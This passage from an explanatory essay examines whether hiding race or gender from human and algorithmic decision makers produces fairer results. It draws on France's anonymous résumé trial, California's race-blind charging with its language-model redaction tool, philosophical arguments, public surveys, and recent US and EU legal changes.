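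According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, the employment service invited firms of this size in eight of France's departments to take part over ten months in 2009 and 2010, and 62% agreed. For each vacancy, an agent picked out applicants with the right skills, and a random draw determined whether the firm received their ordinary résumés or copies without the name, gender, age, address and marital status. The sample was 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*.

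The researchers counted candidates as belonging to a minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. With ordinary résumés, the interview rate for these candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

Part of the explanation is that the firms that volunteered already tended to be more favourable to minority candidates, and anonymity made it harder for them to favour those candidates. Firms that discriminated against minorities may have been more common among the 38% that declined. J-PAL therefore warns that a compulsory scheme might have quite different effects. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial.

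Behaghel and colleagues also found that anonymity stopped recruiters from making allowances for weaker-looking records. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their employment history, and recruiters who favoured these candidates seem to have been more willing to overlook the gaps.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 40% of minority candidates and 20% of the others have such a gap. A recruiter who can see names takes 2 points off for a minority candidate's gap and 10 points off for anyone else's. Minority candidates then lose 0.8 points on average and the others lose 2. If the recruiter takes off 10 points for every gap when names are missing, minority candidates lose 4 points on average and the others still lose 2. The recruiter now applies the same rule to every résumé, but minority candidates go from 1.2 points ahead to 2 points behind.

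Interviews and hires can't show which rule was better. If earlier employers had turned minority candidates away unfairly, a gap in their employment was a less reliable sign of a weak worker, and the allowance made the recruiters' judgements more accurate. If a gap was an equally reliable sign for everyone, the allowance only favoured minority candidates.

### From recruiters to models

Models have the same difficulty with employment gaps, because a blind model can't interpret the same feature differently for two groups. The test that scored one group ten points too low showed this. If past decisions favored minority candidates, a blind model trained on those decisions would shrink that preference, just as it would shrink a bias against them.

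The recruiter chose a penalty, but a blind model trained on past decisions made with names visible learns the average penalty in those decisions. With equal numbers of minority and other candidates in the invented example, two-thirds of the people with employment gaps belong to the minority. The model would take (2 × 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7 points, off everyone with a gap. Minority candidates would end up 0.9 points behind, compared with 2 points when the recruiter reads anonymous résumés. The size of the effect in the French trial therefore doesn't predict the size of the effect for a model, even one trained on the same firms' decisions.

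Firms' decision to volunteer has no counterpart in a model, although the same kind of firm might be the first to adopt a blind model. Gillis and colleagues' result requires a decision maker who sees the group and has beliefs about it that don't come from the score. A simple model trained only on the firm's ratings has no information about the group from outside the score. A large language model might, because it learns associations with names from other text. If an employer gave a language model a blind score alongside a named résumé, the model could reintroduce a group difference, as a committee could.

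### Race-blind charging

Since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to make a first decision about most cases without seeing direct evidence of race. The law covers the decision whether to charge someone with a crime. Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), an official ruling on who pays for the scheme, sets out the steps:

1. Staff or software remove direct indications of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from at least the narrative part of the police report.
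2. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed facts decides whether to charge anyone, but not with which offences.
3. The case then goes to a full review with the original report and all the other evidence.
4. If the full review reverses the first decision, the office records the change and the reason for it.

The final decision is therefore not blind. A prosecutor who reverses the first decision has to explain why, which may discourage changes based on race. Researchers can also use the records to compare the two decisions.

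Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they developed that uses a language model to remove names, mentions of race and relevant physical descriptions from police reports. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 police reports from across the US, 98.2% of narratives contained at least one of these details before redaction, and 3.3% still did after redaction by the latest version.

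Even a perfectly redacted report can contain clues to race. To measure them, the researchers had a language model rate many possible clues, from clothing to places of worship, in 1,445 reports. They then trained simple models to predict from these ratings whether the arrested person was non-white, leaving out the clues that each kind of redaction would remove. The table gives the AUC for people arrested in the same county. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

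| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redaction the law requires | 0.70 |
| What remains after bc2 also removes locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 0.63 |
| County, alleged offence and basic structure of the report only | 0.53 |

The additional redaction removed 43% of the remaining signal, measured against the last row. This applies directly to models, since a model trained on redacted reports could use the same clues. Whether it applies to prosecutors is less certain. Walia and colleagues note that an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse than a language model at guessing race.

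They also raise the possibility that where most people arrested belong to one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may imagine every unnamed suspect as a member of it and treat all suspects more harshly. Redaction can't address this. The effect would resemble that of the blind model that takes 5 points off everybody, which closes the gap without removing the error.

There is little evidence on how blinding affects charging itself. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) reports that charging rates did not change substantially in an early pilot, where there was little sign that the prosecutors had treated races differently beforehand. Yolo County adopted the system in 2021 and found no statistically significant difference in charging by race, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025). Without a comparison to similar cases that prosecutors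 reviewed in the ordinary way, we can't tell from that result whether blinding prevented a difference or there was none to prevent.

According to Poggio, some public defenders argue that prosecutors should consider race as a reason for leniency, because heavier policing brings more Black and brown people into the system. Prosecutors can't do this in a blind first review, much as employers in France couldn't make allowances for minority applicants when résumés were anonymous. Alex Chohlas-Wood, who helped develop the software, agrees that it can't correct disparities in who gets arrested.

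A randomised trial should provide better evidence. Its public registration, *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), describes a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. The main question is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to check whether charging rises overall, in case prosecutors feel less empathy for people whose names they can't see.

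Walia and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the trial had ended, but gave no results. The trial's planners calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if prosecutors had been charging Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often and blind review removed 90% of that difference. If the offices had as little bias as the one in the 2021 pilot, the trial could show no effect even if blinding works where prosecutors are biased.

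## Whether hiding the group is right in itself

The California trial can show whether hiding race changes whom prosecutors charge. Some people would want race hidden even if hiding it changed nothing, because they think a person's race should play no part in the decision. Others support hiding race because they expect it to make the results fairer, and would give it up where it made them worse.

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, connect these two reasons with an old dispute in US constitutional law. Lawyers call the rule against sorting people by group "anticlassification", and the aim of not deepening a group's disadvantage "antisubordination". Segregated schools go against both. The two conflict when a university automatically gives minority applicants 20 points out of 100, because this sorts people by race in order to help a disadvantaged group.

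### Judging people as individuals

The case for blindness as a principle starts from a person's objection to being marked down for other people's ratings. In the firm, the aware model scores an excellent saleswoman ten points below a man with the same file because of the ratings that other women received. Her own work did not cause the difference and cannot remove it. She could make the same objection if the ratings were accurate and women in the firm did perform worse on average.

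One reply is that every prediction about a person relies on what other people did. A model trained without gender still scores the saleswoman using the ratings of everyone whose file looks like hers, so hiding gender only changes which people it compares her with. When a risk score leaves out sex and overstates women's risk, whether a woman is detained depends partly on what men with similar records have done. That doesn't seem to treat her more as an individual.

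Defenders of the principle therefore have to explain why race and sex are special. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness describes several positions. Some philosophers object only to inferences from certain group memberships. Others want decision makers to use more detailed information, so that they compare each person with a narrower group. Benjamin Eidelson allows inferences from race or sex if the decision maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart from the group.

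Frederick Schauer gives blindness firmer support by arguing that equality sometimes requires us to ignore real differences. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Someone who takes this view can accept that group membership is informative and still refuse to use it, so showing that blindness reduces accuracy doesn't refute the view. But the argument is much stronger where the burden is small and everyone shares it. Airport screening makes everyone wait briefly, whereas a blind risk score can keep particular women in jail, and a blind diabetes model can leave particular patients unscreened.

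### Whether a model that uses proxies keeps the rule

In the original worked example, where support experience has no value, the blind model passes the simplest test of the principle, because changing an employee's gender on the record doesn't change the score. Yet the model takes 8 points off people with support experience only because managers marked women down. Whether it follows the principle depends on when using a proxy counts as using group membership, and the encyclopedia entry sets out four tests for this.

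One test is how closely the feature matches the group. Support experience is a close match, since women make up 80% of the people who have it and 80% of the women have it. But there is no obvious cut-off for how close the match must be. The match can also be close in only one direction, as with women's colleges, where nearly all graduates are women but most women studied elsewhere.

Another test is whether the feature predicts the target only because it correlates with the group. Support experience fails if it has no value of its own. If it makes people 4 points better, it passes because it also predicts ratings for a legitimate reason, although the blind model still imposes a false penalty of 6 points on it. This test comes closest to the saleswoman's complaint, but it would work better as a matter of degree than as pass or fail.

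The other two tests depend on history and intention. Under the historical test, support experience might count as a stand-in for gender if the firm used to steer women into support. Under the intention test, it might count only if someone chose it in order to pick out women. The US Supreme Court relied on intention in *Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men. The Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex because nothing showed that the legislature had meant to exclude women. By that standard, a firm that hid gender in good faith has followed the rule, whatever its model learned.

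Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise the deeper objection that social expectations, such as those that steer men towards mathematics and women away from it, are part of what it is to be male or female. On this view, a model that favours mathematics graduates takes sex into account even if its data has no column for sex. Naftali Weinberger replies that we can still ask what the signals of someone's race or sex cause. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, deleting the group from a detailed file never makes a model fully blind to it. But their argument also makes it hard to follow the principle that a model should be blind to group membership, since almost everything in a personnel file is connected with gender in some way.

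### Blindness as a means to better results

People who care mainly about results can still have good reasons to hide group membership. A model given gender copies the managers' whole deduction, and the firm may never find out how large it is. Hiding gender limits the damage, is easy to check, and doesn't depend on the model builder's good intentions. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, warned that basing criminal sentences on characteristics people can't change might worsen unjust disparities.

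A related worry applies even when the data are accurate. If discrimination has left Black applicants with less wealth, a bank that turns them down for having less wealth extends the earlier wrong to lending. Deborah Hellman calls this "compounding injustice" and treats it as a moral reason against the decision that other reasons can outweigh. This worry gives little support to hiding race, however, because the bank's model can compound the injustice without being given anyone's race.

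Someone who values hiding the group for its results has to stop hiding it where that does harm, and this exception is hard to police. To know whether hiding gender helped women, the firm needs evidence of their true performance. It also has to decide whether a better result means promoting more women or making fewer mistakes about them. And a firm that wanted to discriminate could claim the exception as an excuse to use gender.

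Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge the danger of abuse. They suggest that policymakers could keep blindness as the default and demand strong evidence from anyone who departs from it. They also propose comparing the blind and aware models and using the aware one only if it benefits the protected group. The second proposal needs a further condition, because a model that overrated everyone in the group would also qualify.

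### Whether undoing a bias is unequal treatment

Suppose the firm adds ten points to every woman's rating. Women then get a bonus on their ratings that men don't, but a man and a woman whose performance deserves a 70 now both get 70. If the firm owes its employees a correct judgement of their work, adding the points restores equal treatment.

This defence weakens if the bias varies. Suppose half the managers take 20 points off women's ratings and the other half take off nothing. The average deduction is still ten points, but adding ten points to every woman's rating leaves half of them ten points too low and the other half ten points too high. A man who performs at 70 could then lose a promotion to a woman who performs at 65, because her manager was fair and the correction lifted her to 75. He could reasonably complain that the firm had judged them both by their gender.

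The firm could avoid this by having outside assessors mark the work again without knowing who did it. That removes the bias at its source and gives nobody points for being a man or a woman. Masking and averaging fall between these options, since they use gender in training but give a man and a woman with the same file the same score. So the objection to unequal treatment is strongest against a flat correction for a whole group, especially when the evidence for the size of the correction is weak.

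### What people say when blindness has a cost

Nyarko and colleagues tested how firmly people support blinding algorithms to race and gender. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 people, representative of US adults by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read that judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and that an algorithm could estimate the risk each defendant poses to the public. They then chose between an algorithm that ignored race and one that considered it, or made the same choice about gender.

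Among participants who chose without further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Of all these participants, 76% strongly preferred the race-blind tool. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer group-specific), the answers on race imply an average of about −2.2.

Others first read a short summary of an expert argument for using the group. The version about race said that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go for the same ones, so three past arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black man, and a blind tool overestimates his risk. The version about gender said that women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes after release. Average support among these readers was close to zero on the same scale, and the researchers could no longer detect a preference for either tool.

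The researchers repeated the comparison with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers and found shifts of similar size. The lawyers' result surprised them because lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness on principle.

Another 613 members of the public saw release rates instead of an argument. The blind tool always released half of each group. Depending on the version, the race-specific tool's release rates ranged from 30% of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants to the reverse. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool, people answered almost exactly as they did with no information. This suggests that many people oppose using race partly because they assume it will hurt Black defendants.

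The researchers conclude that a large share of the public sees blindness as a means to fair results. The shift is good evidence that many people's preference for blindness is not absolute, but weaker evidence about their reasons. An average near zero means opinion was divided or lukewarm, so the passage didn't persuade people overall to favor using race. The passage was also one-sided, and only about 60 members of the public answered each version.

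Participants also read in the passage that the blind tool misjudges defendants and that this "discriminates on the basis of race". That could change the mind of someone who cares about judging each person correctly, even if they don't care how many Black defendants go free. Participants who chose the race-specific tool often said it would predict better, and almost none clearly mentioned releasing more Black defendants. The passage produced more support than any version that gave only release rates.

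The researchers asked people to choose between two reasons for blindness, one about results and one about treating people as individuals. Only 25% of those without further information chose the reason about results. Support for blindness changed more among people who chose that reason, but it also changed among the others.

Accuracy also mattered in the earlier survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, where the share of people who called using the attribute fair rose from 21% to 42% for race and from 26% to 55% for gender if it improved predictions. Even then, most people did not call the use of race fair, which fits a principled objection better than the later study's average does. We can't tell from either survey which view is right, but both suggest that designers shouldn't assume the public wants blindness however much accuracy is lost.

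### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law contains both ideas. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a firm marks women down for being women. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

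Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, describes how such a case has traditionally worked:

1. The employee shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The employee can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

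The firm would probably defeat a claim of disparate treatment, since its blind model doesn't use gender. It could lose a disparate-impact case, because the model penalises support experience that is irrelevant to the job.

Even the rule against classification has exceptions. A government may use race if it has a compelling reason and tailors the policy narrowly to it, and the standard for sex is somewhat lower. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing tool that considered gender, reasoning that this improved accuracy. The court decided only that the procedure was fair to the defendant, leaving open whether using gender violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

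The two doctrines can also conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued for racial discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have broken the law. Nyarko and colleagues think a developer who compares models on past data is in a better legal position than the city was, since no one has yet earned a promotion under the old rule, but they describe the law on this as a grey area.

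### Whether a race-aware correction is lawful

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang defend race-aware algorithms under the Supreme Court's affirmative action decisions, which have sometimes let a public body use race to remedy its own past discrimination. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that the first question should be whether a race-aware correction discriminates at all. Defending it under those decisions means assuming that it discriminates against white people and so needs a special justification, which is hard to provide.

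Kim answers that developers choose the data, the target and the method, and that different choices can produce equally accurate models that favour different people. No single correct model exists before the developer thinks about race, so someone who does worse under the revised model hasn't necessarily lost anything they were entitled to. Kim compares such revisions with an employer's efforts to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, which courts have allowed.

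By this reasoning, filling gaps in the data or redefining the target is not disparate treatment. The makers of the US health algorithm could therefore check its results by race and switch from predicting spending to predicting illness. Kim accepts that some other corrections are probably unlawful, and places many uses of race at the moment of prediction between these two categories. Separate cut-offs for each group are among the hardest corrections to defend, because they apply different standards to people with the same score.

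Kim's point that there is no neutral starting point is persuasive for choices made before anyone receives a score. It is less persuasive once people have relied on a published rule, as in New Haven. Kim also wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, and that ruling makes any defence based on affirmative action harder.

### US enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has since moved sharply towards anticlassification. Executive Order 14281, signed by President Trump on 23 April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) quotes the order's promise that people are "treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". According to the order, the threat of liability pushes businesses to balance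 their numbers by race.

The Justice Department's rule, which took effect on 10 December 2025, ended disparate-impact liability under the department's regulations for organisations that receive its funding. The department relied on a 2001 Supreme Court decision that the underlying statute, Title VI, bans only intentional discrimination. In that case the Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid.

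The U.S. Department of Transportation later made the same change, and so did the Education Department in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In lending, a rule effective 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", the credit regulator's name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued over that rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

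The changes in employment matter most for the firm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC's chair said in May 2025 that the agency would no longer pursue disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral practices with unequal results. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October a proposal to withdraw the agency's guidelines on hiring tests had reached the White House for review.

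In July 2026 the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary corrections. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guidelines had described when an employer could take race or sex into account after finding that its practices might harm a group. An employer that relied on them in good faith could use that as a defence in court. A firm that adds points to women's scores can no longer count on that defence.

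Title VII itself hasn't changed, and the National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it. Seyfarth sees an opportunity for private suits over hiring software. Scott (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, told the EEOC's chair that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disparate-impact claims. The firm using the blind model is therefore unlikely to face a federal investigation, but its employees could still sue.

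The government is partly right that disparate-impact liability makes organisations think about groups. The firm can't discover the gap in its scores without knowing who is a woman, and a lower cut-off for women would be a quick way to close it. But the firm could instead stop using support experience or replace the managers' ratings with a better target. Either change could answer a disparate-impact claim without treating anyone differently because of their sex.

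### European rules on sensitive data

The European Union has instead made it easier to use group data to look for bias. Its data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally let developers of high-risk systems use these data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved that permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

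The amendment describes detecting and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest". It still allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
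- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Sex is not one of the special categories, so the firm could check its scores for a gender gap under the ordinary data protection rules. It would need to rely on Article 4a to do the same for ethnic origin. The article covers only the use of data, not whether the firm may then apply different cut-offs to different groups.

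The new permission is already in force, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. For other systems, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. The deletion rule also makes repeated checks harder. A firm that corrects its model and retrains it a year later may have to collect data on ethnic origin again to find out whether the bias has returned.
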